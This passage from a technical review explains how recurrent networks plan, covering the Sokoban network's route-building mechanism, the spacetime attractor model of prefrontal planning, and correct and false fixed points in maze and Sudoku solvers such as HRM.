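Here x − 1 and x + 1 are the squares to the left and right. turns(x) collects activity from neighbouring squares where a route in another direction would join this one, and c is smaller than a and b. rivals(x) is the activity of the other directions at x. The last term, board(x), comes from the walls, boxes and targets.

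That last term also stops a route from growing too far. In one box-right channel, the extension kernels spread activity onto the squares of the box and the target. The encoder and the channels that mark targets cancel this activity by adding negative values at those squares. Walls have a similar effect.

### A blocked route and its replacement

Suppose a level has one box at B2, one target at B5 and a wall at B4. Without the wall, three pushes to the right would solve it.

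| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | player | floor | wall | wall | wall |
| **B** | floor | box | floor | wall | target |
| **C** | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| **D** | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |

The table below traces a simplified network that extends each piece of route by one square per tick (the real network runs three layers per tick). The table omits unsuccessful side branches and assumes that "right" starts out stronger than "down" at the box.

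| Tick | Growing from the box | Growing from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Right" is strong at B2 and "down" is weak | "Up" is active at C5 |
| 1 | "Right" spreads to B3 | "Right" appears at C4, round the corner |
| 2 | The wall makes "right" negative at B4 | "Right" spreads back to C3 |
| 3 | "Right" fades at B3 | "Right" spreads back to C2 |
| 4 | "Right" fades at B2, which frees "down" | "Down" at B2 gains support from C2 |
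| 5 | "Down" wins at B2 | The two pieces now form one route |

The new route is down, right three times, then up. It takes five pushes instead of three.

The network can abandon the blocked route without a separate procedure because its kernels multiply and add, so they carry negative values as well as positive ones. A negative value at B4, multiplied by the backward weight b, lowers the activity at B3, and the same then happens at B2. Taufeeque and colleagues call this backtracking. Likewise, when a route growing back from a target hits a wall, the forward kernels carry the negative value towards the target.

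The rivals term produces the choice at B2. Each direction at a square suppresses the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left, a mechanism called winner-takes-all. While "right" was strong, it suppressed "down", and once "right" weakened, "down" could replace it.

The player also needs a route. To push the box down from B2, the player has to stand on A2 and move down, so an agent-down channel copies the box-down channel shifted one square up. The agent channels' own extension kernels connect the player at A1 to A2. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the player's square, which here is "right". Once the player has moved, the encoder adds activity of the opposite sign in response to the new picture, which erases the completed move from the plan.

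### Two boxes that cross the same square

Winner-takes-all selection causes a problem when two boxes have to leave the same square in different directions. Suppose the network plans to push the first box right and, later, the second box down. If both moves were in short-term channels, "right" would erase "down" before the second box arrived.

Later moves therefore need the long-term channels, which are outside the competition. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a later move gets from the long-term channels to a short-term one by adding up what each channel contributes to the gates of one short-term "down" channel. They averaged these contributions over squares where a push to the right came first and a push down came later.

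Before the first push, the short-term "right" channel contributes a large negative amount to the gate j, which controls how much new content enters the cell, and this keeps j nearly shut. The long-term "down" channel already contributes to the output gate o, but little gets through because the layer's output is o multiplied by a function of the cell. After the first box has moved, "right" switches off at that square, j opens, and "down" appears in the short-term channel.

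This explanation fits the measured contributions well, but the measurements are not interventions. A stronger test would be to hold j open before the first push and see whether the later move appears too early.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested backtracking by intervening on the network in a 20 by 20 level. The route growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the straight kernels are stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another. Negative activity then spread back from the second wall, and the route from the junction weakened. An alternative grew until it met the route coming from the box. When they replaced the negative values near the second wall with positive values of the same size, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

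They repeated this edit in cases across 512 levels where a planned square had lost more than half its activity in one step and a neighbouring square's activity had just been negative. Making the neighbour's activity positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to short-term channels also turning negative when the network favours one direction over another or avoids a move that would trap a box.

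Making the neighbour positive removes the negative signal, but it also supports the planned square, because the extension kernels spread positive activity too. Some of the squares may have survived because of this support. Setting the neighbour to zero would have tested more fairly whether the negative value was responsible.

The winner-takes-all mechanism was tested on a level with two equally good routes, right then down or down then right. Both were active at first, and "down" won within a couple of steps. Setting the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero kept both routes active. This is direct evidence that the network chooses between routes through those weights, though it comes from a single purpose-built level.

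The mechanism also explains why the network fails on large boards. Its activity fades as a route gets longer, and it rarely extends a route beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each added square cut activity by 10%, for example, 21% would remain after 15 squares and only about 1.5% after 40. The network was trained on 10 by 10 boards, where weights strong enough to sustain longer routes would have helped little.

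Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the recurrent weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. The network could then solve a 40 by 40 version of the level with the junction, which it had failed at 30 by 30. It could also solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before the change.

A factor of 1.4 was too high. The plan got stuck in a loop on the 40 by 40 level, and activity elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. Activity that grows with every square is hard for a negative signal to erase, so we would expect these failures from the example above, where 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08 but 0.9 × 1.4 is 1.26.

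The success of scaling the weights by 1.2 is good evidence that fading activity was the obstacle. It is weaker evidence about the extension kernels in particular, because the change affected all the weights through which the hidden state feeds back into itself. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

These tests used one trained network. Four others with the same design also have short-term and long-term path channels, and Bush and colleagues saw routes grow from both ends in a network they had trained separately. Other networks of this design therefore probably build routes in a similar way. Taufeeque and colleagues say they are fairly confident of this but can't prove it.

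When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the kernels that connect one box-down channel to another, most did not show the idealised pattern. The idealised behaviour may come from many imperfect kernels acting together.

### Whether this is search

The researchers agree that the network builds and revises routes, but disagree about whether this counts as search. The group that did most of the research has changed its wording over time.

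In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches, partly because they had not found it holding rival plans at the same time or giving each plan its own value.

Yet in a post about the same work, Taufeeque and colleagues already called the network a mesa-optimiser, but added that it might not behave like a utility maximiser. A mesa-optimiser searches by definition, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless "search" is used more loosely in one of them.

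Bush and colleagues described the planning as closely resembling parallel bidirectional search. In the plans they decoded, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Sometimes a longer route replaced a short one that proved impossible, or two boxes swapped targets. Plans also adapted when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. These were selected examples, but analysis of the weights has since confirmed that routes grow from both ends and revealed a mechanism for giving up a blocked route.

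In the earlier version of the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues went further and likened the activity in path channels to a value function, which in an ordinary search program estimates how good a position or plan is. They argued that the extension kernels spread information about good and bad outcomes along a route, and that the network chooses the route with the strongest activity. The title included the terms "learned search" and "value function".

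The title and abstract of the published version contain neither phrase. In that version, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" and part of a learned transition model. But they have not entirely dropped the stronger reading. Their conference slides mention "sort of a value function", call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", and define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion.

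**Does activity measure value?** The best evidence comes from an experiment in the earlier version. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with both routes already in its hidden state, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, whose last squares appeared with more activity because they were straight ahead. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one still two, the network chose the shorter one.

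The network thus seems to choose whichever route connects first and most strongly. Every extra step in Sokoban reduces the reward, so a value function that matched the training reward would have rated the 7-square route higher. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that the activity doesn't capture route length, and regard this as a harmless difference between the network's values and the training reward. But it could equally be a reason not to call the activity a value.

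This process can be compared to breadth-first search, which extends all routes one step at a time and returns the first to reach the goal. Breadth-first search never calculates a value for a route, but if all steps are equally long, the first route to arrive is also the shortest. The Sokoban network can normally find the shorter route in the same way, since each layer extends a route by one square. The experiment gave the longer route a head start, so the order of arrival no longer indicated length. The result shows that the network has no independent measure of length, but not that its usual way of choosing is poor.

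| Condition for search | What the evidence shows | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates several plans | Two complete routes for a box can be active at once | Yes |
| Predicts their outcomes | Kernels encode where a push takes a box, but not the resulting state of the whole board | Partly |
| Evaluates them | Walls and dead ends weaken a route, but its strength doesn't measure its length | Depends on whether checking that a route is possible counts |
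| Selects the best | The strongest direction at each square wins | Depends on whether "strongest" can mean "best" |

The finding in the first row overturns one of the reasons for the 2024 conclusion. The second row shows the clearest difference between the network and a conventional Sokoban solver, which would represent the positions of all the boxes after each push. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such unified state in the network, which works on each box separately. This may be why it occasionally tries to put two boxes on the same target, although nobody has traced that failure to the weights.

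The network meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning because it forms routes, rejects those that lead into walls, and acts on what remains. I would also call this search in a loose sense, because competing routes exist at the same time and some process selects between them. The evidence doesn't support calling it search in the stricter sense of comparing the predicted values of whole plans.

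The Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser only in the loose sense, which also covers some very simple systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the work that led to the Sokoban project, describes a recurrent network for mazes without loops. The network marks dead ends and works inwards until only the path between two goals is left. It does not generate or compare candidate routes. The post still calls it "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two goals, but concedes that it is of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimisers. The Sokoban network does considerably more, but its range of goals is also narrow. The squares marked as targets specify its goal, and there is no evidence that it could pursue a different kind of goal by the same means.

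### What remains unexplained

The mechanism explains how the network finds a route for a box, but not how it chooses which box to move. The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which reduces walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how or when the network makes these switches.

Small changes, such as moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, also sometimes make the network choose another route even when that route is no better. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, as long as the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The extension kernels alone don't explain this, so something else must help guide the routes.

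Part of the answer may be in the 21 unlabelled channels. The paper describes them in one place as not very useful, but elsewhere says that they are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues call them heuristics and are confident that they influence moves only through the short-term path channels, because several of those channels predict the next move almost perfectly. That doesn't follow, because a channel could predict a move very well even if other channels also helped to cause it.

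Some of the labelled channels are also doubtful. One channel listed as combining several directions is informally described as "unclear", with a note that a single square in it seems to track either the passage of time or the expected reward. Activity at that square stays constant for half the episode and then rises steadily.

With a complete account of the algorithm, someone could write it as an ordinary program and check that the program makes the same plans as the network. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to code such a description of the network's internal causes and effects, but they list this among the methods that did not work well.

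## Planning by settling into an attractor

The Sokoban network grows a route over several ticks, but nobody has shown whether the finished route is an attractor. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen and colleagues built a network whose resting states, or attractors, are whole future paths by design. They call it a spacetime attractor and propose that the prefrontal cortex plans in much the same way. The first version of their paper appeared in 2025, and the journal eLife published the final version in October 2026.

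### From a ring to a path

The design extends the ring attractor, a network that stores a direction, such as the way an animal is facing. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and it excites neurons with similar preferred directions and inhibits the others. Activity therefore settles into a single bump, whose position on the ring represents the stored direction. Noisy inputs can move the bump, but the connections don't allow two bumps at once.

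In a spacetime attractor, each neuron stands for a place and a delay, such as being on a certain square in three moves. Four rules determine the activity:

- Neurons for places one move apart excite each other if their delays also differ by one.
- Neurons for different places at the same delay inhibit each other, because the agent can't be in two places at once.
- One input marks the agent's current place at delay 0.
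- Another input gives every neuron the reward available at its place and delay.

Together these rules favour sets of neurons that form a continuous path through rewarding places. Each delay has its own reward input, so the goal can change over time, as when someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four.

The idea of separate groups of neurons comes from recordings of mice and monkeys. When the animals have to carry out a sequence of actions, different groups of prefrontal neurons represent different steps, and all the groups are active at the same time.

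### The update rule

Let r(δ, i) be the firing rate of the neuron for being at place i in δ moves, and z(δ, i) its logarithm. A(i, j) is 1 if the agent can move from place j to place i, and 0 otherwise. At each iteration, z changes according to

τ · Δz(δ, i) = −z(δ, i) + β · R(δ, i) + log Σⱼ A(i, j) · r(δ−1, j) + log Σₖ A(k, i) · r(δ+1, k)

R is the reward, and β sets how much it counts (usually 9). With τ = 50, each iteration covers only a fiftieth of the distance to the value that the inputs call for. The network then rescales the rates at each delay so that they add up to 1, which provides the inhibition. When it comes to rest, the rates satisfy

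r(δ, i) ∝ exp(β · R(δ, i)) × Σⱼ A(i, j) · r(δ−1, j) × Σₖ A(k, i) · r(δ+1, k)

The logarithms in the first formula turn into multiplication in the second. A place therefore needs reward, a way in from the previous place and a way out to the next one. If there is no way in, even a very large reward can't make the place part of the plan.

The main version plans six moves ahead and runs for 400 iterations before each move. The agent then steps to the neighbouring place with the most activity at delay 1, and the rest of the plan shifts one delay closer to the present.

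### Two routes on a small grid

One example is a 3 by 3 grid with a wall in the middle and two four-move routes from the start to the goal.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| start | U1 | U2 |
| L1 | wall | U3 |
| L2 | L3 | goal |

With four moves available, U1 competes with L1 at delay 1, U2 with L2 at delay 2, and U3 with L3 at delay 3. Suppose noise has given the upper route 52% of the activity at each of these delays. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each pass moves the rates all the way to the values on the right-hand side of the resting formula, instead of a fiftieth of the way.

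The start square supports U1 and L1 equally, so the odds of U1 against L1 become those of U2 against L2. The same goes for U3 and L3. U2 gets support from both U1 and U3, so its odds against L2 become the product of the odds for U1 and U3. As a result, all the odds are squared every two passes. The upper route's share rises from 52% to 58% after four passes, 78% after eight and 99% after twelve. If each route had only two squares between start and goal, the lead would not grow in this simplified version, because no disputed square would have disputed squares on both sides.

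An exact tie would remain a tie, so the even split is also a fixed point. It is a saddle, like the ones between the memories of the flip-flop network, and with noise the hand-built network always leaves it eventually. When Jensen and colleagues ran their network 1,000 times on a problem with two equally good routes, it settled on different routes in different runs, with no strong preference for either.

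A shorter route has an advantage because an agent that reaches the goal one move earlier and stays there collects one more step of reward. If the goal is worth 1 more than other squares, that extra step multiplies the path's weight by e⁹, or about 8,100. The hand-built network reliably settled on the shorter of two unequal routes, but it settled on the longer one when its state started close to that route. The longer route is therefore also an attractor, with a smaller basin. The Sokoban network also settled on the longer route when that route had a head start.

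### Planning as inference

The update rule comes from an approach called planning as inference, which assumes that the future will turn out well and asks which path the agent probably took. Start with an agent that moves at random, which gives each path a probability p(path). Then let the probability of success grow exponentially with the total reward along the path. By Bayes' rule,

p(path | success) ∝ p(path) · exp(β · total reward)

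The forward-backward algorithm computes exactly how probable each place is at each moment. A neural network implementing it would need three sets of neurons for every delay: one for information from earlier in the path, one for information from later, and one for their product. The spacetime attractor needs only one set per delay because it treats the delays as if they were independent.

On the grid above, this approximation is useful because it makes the spacetime attractor concentrate on one route, which an agent can follow. The exact method would give every square on both routes a probability of 50%, without recording which squares belong to the same route.

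The network matches probability theory only loosely, because its connections use the map A instead of the probabilities in the derivation. Jensen and colleagues therefore also used an optimisation algorithm to find the connections that best reproduced the exact probabilities. The resulting wiring was much the same, with additional weak links between more distant delays. They say that the network in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, which is also based on planning as inference, has very similar dynamics. Its groups of neurons represent fixed positions in the plan (first, second, third), whereas those of the spacetime attractor represent times relative to the present.

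### Earlier models of path planning

In most earlier attractor models of route-finding, the path unfolds over time. In *Attractor Network Dynamics Enable Preplay and Rapid Path Planning in Maze-like Environments*, a bump of activity starts at the agent's location and travels around the walls to the goal when the goal receives a weak input. In *Can the brain use waves to solve planning problems?* (2021), a stable bump marks the start while waves of activity spread from the goal and interact with the bump. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) reviews similar bumps and waves in models of the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation.

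Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, had already modelled planning in the prefrontal cortex as activity that spreads through a population of small columns of neurons until it produces a trajectory. *REMI* (2025) plans by updating a representation of position one step at a time towards the goal. A 2011 model by Katori and colleagues is closer to a changing set of attractors. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) describes it as a model in which brief changes in connection strength reorganise the attractors during the task.

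A search for fixed points can therefore reveal a plan in a spacetime attractor, where a single fixed point contains the whole route. In a model with a travelling bump, the same search would find places where the bump can rest, but not the route between them.

### What trained networks learned

The hand-built network proves that a plan can be an attractor, but not that training would produce one. To find out, Jensen and colleagues trained ordinary recurrent networks with 800 units on 4 by 4 mazes. During a planning period before the first move, each network received the agent's location and all future rewards. The reward input then fell to zero, so the network had to store either the rewards or a plan. The training target at each step was only the best next move, never a later one, and training also penalised large weights and high activity.

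They tested the hand-built model on four tasks and trained networks on three of them.

| Task | What changes | Did the trained networks represent the path over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Nothing | Not trained |
| New goal | The goal moves between trials | No |
| Moving goal | The goal also moves during a trial | Only when the reward input stopped after planning |
| Reward landscape | Every place has a new random reward at every moment, for six moves | Yes |

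The clearest results come from five networks trained on the reward landscape. Linear decoders could read the agent's later positions from the hidden state at the end of the planning period. A decoder could succeed just by learning that an agent on a particular square usually goes to a particular neighbour, so Jensen and colleagues excluded all trials with the agent on one square from training and tested the decoder on those trials. A decoder trained at one moment to read the position two moves ahead also worked at other moments, as we would expect if the plan moves along a conveyor belt.

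The weights contained a map of the maze. Jensen and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that represented each place and delay, then measured how strongly these directions influenced one another. The influences between neighbouring delays had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of the maze on which the network was trained, and 0.72 with the maps of other mazes. The second correlation is high, probably because all the mazes share the same grid and most pairs of squares are unconnected in all of them. The gap between the two correlations is therefore better evidence that the weights contained a map of the training maze than the 0.91 alone.

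Networks trained on the easier tasks did not reliably learn this solution. They tended to represent whether the agent would visit a square, but not when, and they failed on the reward landscape. Networks trained on the reward landscape could also do the easier tasks, but with larger weights and more activity than those tasks require. Networks with fewer than about 300 units neither represented the whole future nor performed well.

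Like the networks from the easier tasks, the Sokoban network has a hidden state that shows where a box will move much better than exactly when. The targets in Sokoban never move, so the network gains little in training from keeping a separate copy of the board for each future moment.

Other networks received a different maze on every trial, with the walls as input. They did almost as well as networks trained on one maze. Their hidden states represented future moves from one square to another, and a wall specifically inhibited the moves that would pass through it. Walls have a similar effect on the path channels in Sokoban.

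### One resting plan or several

To test for attractors, Jensen and colleagues gave a trained network two good paths to the same place. Squares had a reward of 1.0 on the better path and 0.7 on the other. Once the network had settled on the better path, they pushed its hidden state towards a single square on the other path at a delay of two moves.

A weak push had almost no effect, but a strong one made the network represent the whole other path, including the squares at delays the researchers had not pushed. Equally strong pushes in random directions did little. This is good evidence that the squares of a path support one another, because if the network remembered each delay independently, only the pushed delay would have changed.

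When the push ended, the trained network returned to the better path, but the hand-built one stayed on the worse path, which is therefore another of its attractors. Jensen and colleagues conclude that, without the push, the trained network has only one stable fixed point, which may make it less likely to get stuck on a poor plan. They inferred this from pushes in one environment and did not search for other fixed points, so they may have missed some.

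If they are right, the number of attractors is a poor guide to whether a network plans. With the maze and rewards held constant, this network has one resting state, but a network that only stored a description of the maze might also have one. A map of basins, which was informative for the flip-flop network, would show a single basin here. To recognise the resting state as a plan, a researcher has to decode it, change the rewards, and check that the decoded path changes to suit them.

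Plotting the trained networks' activity would not help much either, because its effective number of dimensions was between 50 and 100 late in the planning period. Jensen and colleagues think the mechanism would have been hard to discover from low-dimensional projections. They found it because they had a specific hypothesis about which directions to look for. This makes the method harder to use on an agent when nobody has a hypothesis about how it plans.

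All of these networks learned from correct actions. Jensen and colleagues chose supervised training because it is more stable and needs less computing power, and because they doubt that the brain learns such representations from scratch by reward. They expect reinforcement learning to give similar results but have not tried it. The results may differ, though, because the two kinds of training often produced different attractors in Kononov and colleagues' experiments.

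### The reviewers' objections

eLife published the reviews of Jensen and colleagues' paper in March 2026. Its editors called the evidence for most of the claims solid, but thought it unclear whether the dynamics had the defining features of attractors. One reviewer pointed out that the trained networks ran for few time steps relative to how slowly their units change. The other asked whether the paths would persist without continuing input.

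In the revised paper, Jensen and colleagues removed the reward input from the hand-built network after it had settled, and the plan disappeared, leaving activity spread around the agent's location. The paths in this network are therefore attractors only while the input lasts, unlike the directions in a ring attractor. The trained networks kept their plans after the reward input stopped, but they only had to do so for six moves, or 60 iterations, which is 12 times the time constant of their units. That is long enough to carry out the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan would last indefinitely.

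The first reviewer also suspected that the reward input already contains most of the plan. Jensen and colleagues reply that they study how to plan when the rewards are known, and they discuss where an animal might get this information, such as from instructions or from knowing what checkmate looks like. I think the objection is only partly right. The network still has to work out which squares it can reach in time, and when to accept a poor square now for a better one later. But an agent that first had to discover where the rewards will be at each future moment would face a much harder problem.

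According to the second reviewer, the representation is new but the planning algorithm is not, because older methods could also use a separate state for each place and time. Jensen and colleagues accept this in the revised paper and compare the number of operations required. With N places and T delays, the simplest version of the successor representation would need on the order of N³T³ operations, while the spacetime attractor needs about N²T². The reviewer also asked about older attractor networks that produce sequences. Jensen and colleagues answer that those networks represent the elements of a sequence one after another, whereas theirs represents them all at once.

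The reviewer's most serious concern was how short the examples were. In response, Jensen and colleagues tested the hand-built network on 10 by 10 mazes without noise, and ignored the goal's reward at delays too short to reach the goal. The network reliably planned 15 moves and sometimes 30. Without this help, its most common error was a plan that jumped straight from the start to the goal. To cover a journey of 40 moves, they also combined a network that planned a sequence of regions with one that planned the moves within each region.

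These additions don't handle problems where the agent's actions change the map, as every push in Sokoban does. Jensen and colleagues suggest that neurons for "being at the key" could enable later moves through a door, but they have not built such a network. Giving every arrangement of the board its own neuron would be impractical, because four boxes and a player can be arranged on 64 open squares in about 38 million ways, and the network would need that many neurons for each delay. The Sokoban network avoids this by planning for each box separately.

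### Whether a finished Sokoban plan comes to rest

The two networks share some mechanisms. The plan-extension kernels in Sokoban connect squares that are one push apart, as the map A does, and rival directions at a square compete until one wins. The input is constant during thinking steps, so if the Sokoban network also settles as the spacetime attractor does, another thinking step should leave a finished plan unchanged. The finished plan should then be part of a fixed point, or at least a slow point.

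Nobody appears to have published a fixed-point analysis of a DRC network. The closest studies held the board constant while the agent took extra thinking steps, up to five in Bush and colleagues' work and up to 128 in Taufeeque and colleagues'. They measured which levels the agent solved and how good the decoded plans were, but not whether the hidden state stopped changing.

Their findings are compatible with settling but don't establish it. The benefit levels off after about six steps, as expected if most plans are finished by then. The slight decline afterwards suggests that some hidden states continue to change, or that some settle on a worse plan. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent solved the puzzle with or without thinking, but after thinking it delivered a different box first and then had to walk back for the others. If the network had settled in that level,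 it had settled on the slower of the two solutions.

Researchers could test the prediction with the released network:

1. Show the network one board for several hundred thinking steps, and record how far the hidden state moves at each step. Compare whole steps and not single ticks, because a state that changes from tick to tick may still repeat exactly every three ticks.
2. Measure the path channels separately from the rest, because the square that seems to track time or expected reward might go on changing after the plan is complete.
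3. Start Sussillo and Barak's search from the late states, to distinguish fixed points from slow drift. They can find the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian by applying it repeatedly to vectors, without ever writing out the full matrix.
4. Read the route from the path channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues showed can be done without a probe. Then let the agent move, and check whether it follows that route.
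5. Push the path channels towards a rival route, stop pushing, and continue the thinking steps. Repeat this with random pushes of the same size.

| What the path channels do | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Come to rest on a complete route, which the agent then follows | A finished plan is a resting state |
| Come to rest on an incomplete route | The network stops planning before it has a solution |
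| Alternate between routes | The network is in a limit cycle and has not chosen |
| Change without repeating | Extra thinking has no natural end point |

The fifth step is more informative than showing that the network comes to rest, which would not be enough by itself. If the rival route persists after the push, the network can come to rest on either of two plans for the same board, and the hidden state must be storing the choice between them. If the first route returns, the Sokoban network settles on one answer for each problem, like the trained networks of Jensen and colleagues.

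There is already some weak evidence for the first outcome. When two routes were equally good, Taufeeque and colleagues could keep the agent on either one by editing only its first step. But the agent was moving, and after one step along a route, that route is the shorter of the two. Repeating the edit during thinking steps, while the agent is still at the start, would remove this advantage.

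## Correct and incorrect fixed points in recurrent puzzle solvers

Even if the Sokoban network does settle on a route, that route may not solve the level. Nobody has measured how often this happens in Sokoban, but several groups have studied the same question in recurrent networks that solve mazes and Sudokus. Such a network takes the whole puzzle as input, updates its hidden state many times and outputs a complete answer. It is not an agent, because it never makes a move. Researchers train it on puzzles paired with solutions, so it learns from the right answer for every square instead of from reward. The puzzle also stays the same during the updates, so the network could reach the resting states that a fixed-point search would find.

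### Correct answers from a state that keeps moving

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) compares two maze solvers of equal size. Earlier researchers had trained both on 9 by 9 mazes that had no loops and always started in a dead end. DT-Net is a recurrent network that can apply the same update any number of times. PI-Net is an implicit network, whose output is defined as a fixed point of its update, which a numerical solver searches for. Both can solve much larger mazes if they run for longer. After 3,000 updates, DT-Net solved every test maze with no loops and a dead-end start, up to 99 by 99.

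To find out where the hidden states end up, Knutson and colleagues discarded the first 3,000 updates and recorded the next 400. In DT-Net, the distance between successive states often levelled off above zero or kept rising and falling, so they used topological data analysis to work out what shape the recorded states form:

1. Put a small ball around each recorded state and let all the balls grow at the same rate.
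2. Count the separate pieces that the balls form, and the loops that surround a hole.
3. Keep only the pieces and loops that last over a wide range of ball sizes, since the others are probably accidents of spacing.

A single piece without a loop indicates a fixed point. Two pieces without loops mean that the state jumps back and forth between two points, and two pieces with a loop each mean that it jumps between two rings. The table shows the results for DT-Net on 100 mazes of each size.

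| Maze size | Fixed point | Two points | Two rings | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 15 | 79 | 0 | 6 |
| 19 by 19 | 0 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 by 29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 39 by 39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 by 49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| 59 by 59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

DT-Net rarely reached a fixed point, but its answers were correct. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze, including the largest (69 by 69), but got some of those wrong.

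The hidden state can keep changing while the answer stays constant, because the output layer turns many hidden states into the same picture and training didn't favour any one of them. For example, the state of the one-unit network with a weight of −2 alternates between two values, but its output is constant if that output is the absolute value of h. A program that waits for the hidden state to stop changing would never stop such a network, although the answer may have been ready long before.

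The shape of the long-run states also revealed little about how DT-Net solves mazes. Knutson and colleagues learned more by comparing its answers with those of dead-end filling, which closes off dead ends until only the path remains. The two agreed on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. They even made the same mistakes on mazes with loops, where dead-end filling leaves the loop in the answer because it has no dead end to start from. But when the start could have several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have worked. DT-Net has learned something close to dead-end filling, and the difference shows up only in mazes unlike those in training.

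### Resting on a wrong answer

The best-known network of this kind is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 puzzles. It updates a low-level state several times for each update of a high-level state, and it reads its answer from the high-level state. These updates are grouped into segments, and the model runs up to 16 segments per puzzle. *Less is More* (2025) introduced a simpler relative, the Tiny Recursive Model, which updates both states with a single two-layer network.

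HRM's training method assumes that the model comes to rest on the solution. If z* is a fixed point of the update F, then its dependence on the weights θ is

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ ≈ ∂F/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian at z*. The approximation on the right saves a great deal of computation, because training then has to consider only the last update. It is justified only if z* really is a fixed point and J is small. The Tiny Recursive Model trains through a full round of updates instead, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), and solves 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus on which HRM scored 55.0%.

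Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether HRM stays on a solution once it finds one. It did on hard puzzles like those in training. They then took completed Sudokus and blanked out a single row or cell. On these very easy puzzles, HRM was stable only about 75% of the time. It sometimes found the answer and then changed it, and it occasionally got a puzzle with one blank wrong in every segment. This is possible because nothing forces the model to copy the digits it is given. Ren and Liu attribute the instability to HRM having seen only very hard puzzles, which gave it little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged.

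Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from segment to segment, but on a single puzzle it usually stayed roughly constant and then dropped to zero almost at once. Averaging can hide such jumps. If ten puzzles each go from wrong to right at a different segment, the average error falls by a tenth per segment, although no puzzle improved gradually.

HRM failed in two ways. Sometimes the hidden state wandered or oscillated without settling, and sometimes it converged to a false fixed point, where the answer was wrong. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the model from many states around a true and a false fixed point. It reached the solution in one or two segments when it started nearer the true point, but stayed at the false point for many segments or permanently when it started nearer that one. A point that the hidden state eventually leaves is closer to a slow point than to an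 attractor, so the false fixed points may include both types.

An incorrect fixed point may be a grid that looks almost right. Ren and Liu score a grid by counting repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. If we swap two digits that share a row and a box in a correct grid, the row and box stay valid, but each of the two columns now contains a repeat, so the score is 2. Correcting only one of the two cells raises the score to 3, because the restored digit then appears twice in the row, in the box and in the other cell's column. A process that changed one cell at a time and accepted only improvements would therefore get stuck. In the example Ren and Liu examined, the incorrect fixed point was a shallow minimum of this score, though they say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises it.

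### From 55.0% to 96.9%

If the model gets stuck in different places from different starts, it should benefit from several attempts. Adding noise directly to HRM's hidden state didn't work consistently, so Ren and Liu varied the attempts in other ways:

- **Relabelling** renames the digits, for instance by exchanging all 3s and 7s. The puzzle is logically the same, but the model treats it as new. They made nine such versions of each puzzle.
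- **Bootstrapping** runs ten copies of the model saved at different points in the second half of training.
- **Data mixing** adds easier versions of the training puzzles, with some of the blanks filled in. This is a change to training and not an extra attempt.

With relabelling or bootstrapping, the final answer is the majority vote among the attempts that the model halted on its own.

| Method | Without data mixing | With data mixing |
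|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Bootstrapping | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelling | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Data mixing also eliminated the failures on very easy puzzles, which supports the explanation that HRM lacked practice with them.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM seems to guess rather than reason. They say it sticks to the first fixed point it finds, and that most of its segments make no real progress. They argue that extra attempts help a guesser much more than a deliberate reasoner. However, extra attempts also help methods that improve their answer at every step. Hill climbing, for example, makes steady progress but may stop at a local optimum, so running it from several starting points makes it more likely to find the best solution. The gain from voting is good evidence that where HRM ends up depends on how the puzzle is presented and which copy of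 the model is used, but it isn't evidence of what happens within an attempt.

### Guessing or refinement

Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied the same model in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, but instead describe HRM as iteratively refining a solution while taking account of the puzzle's constraints.

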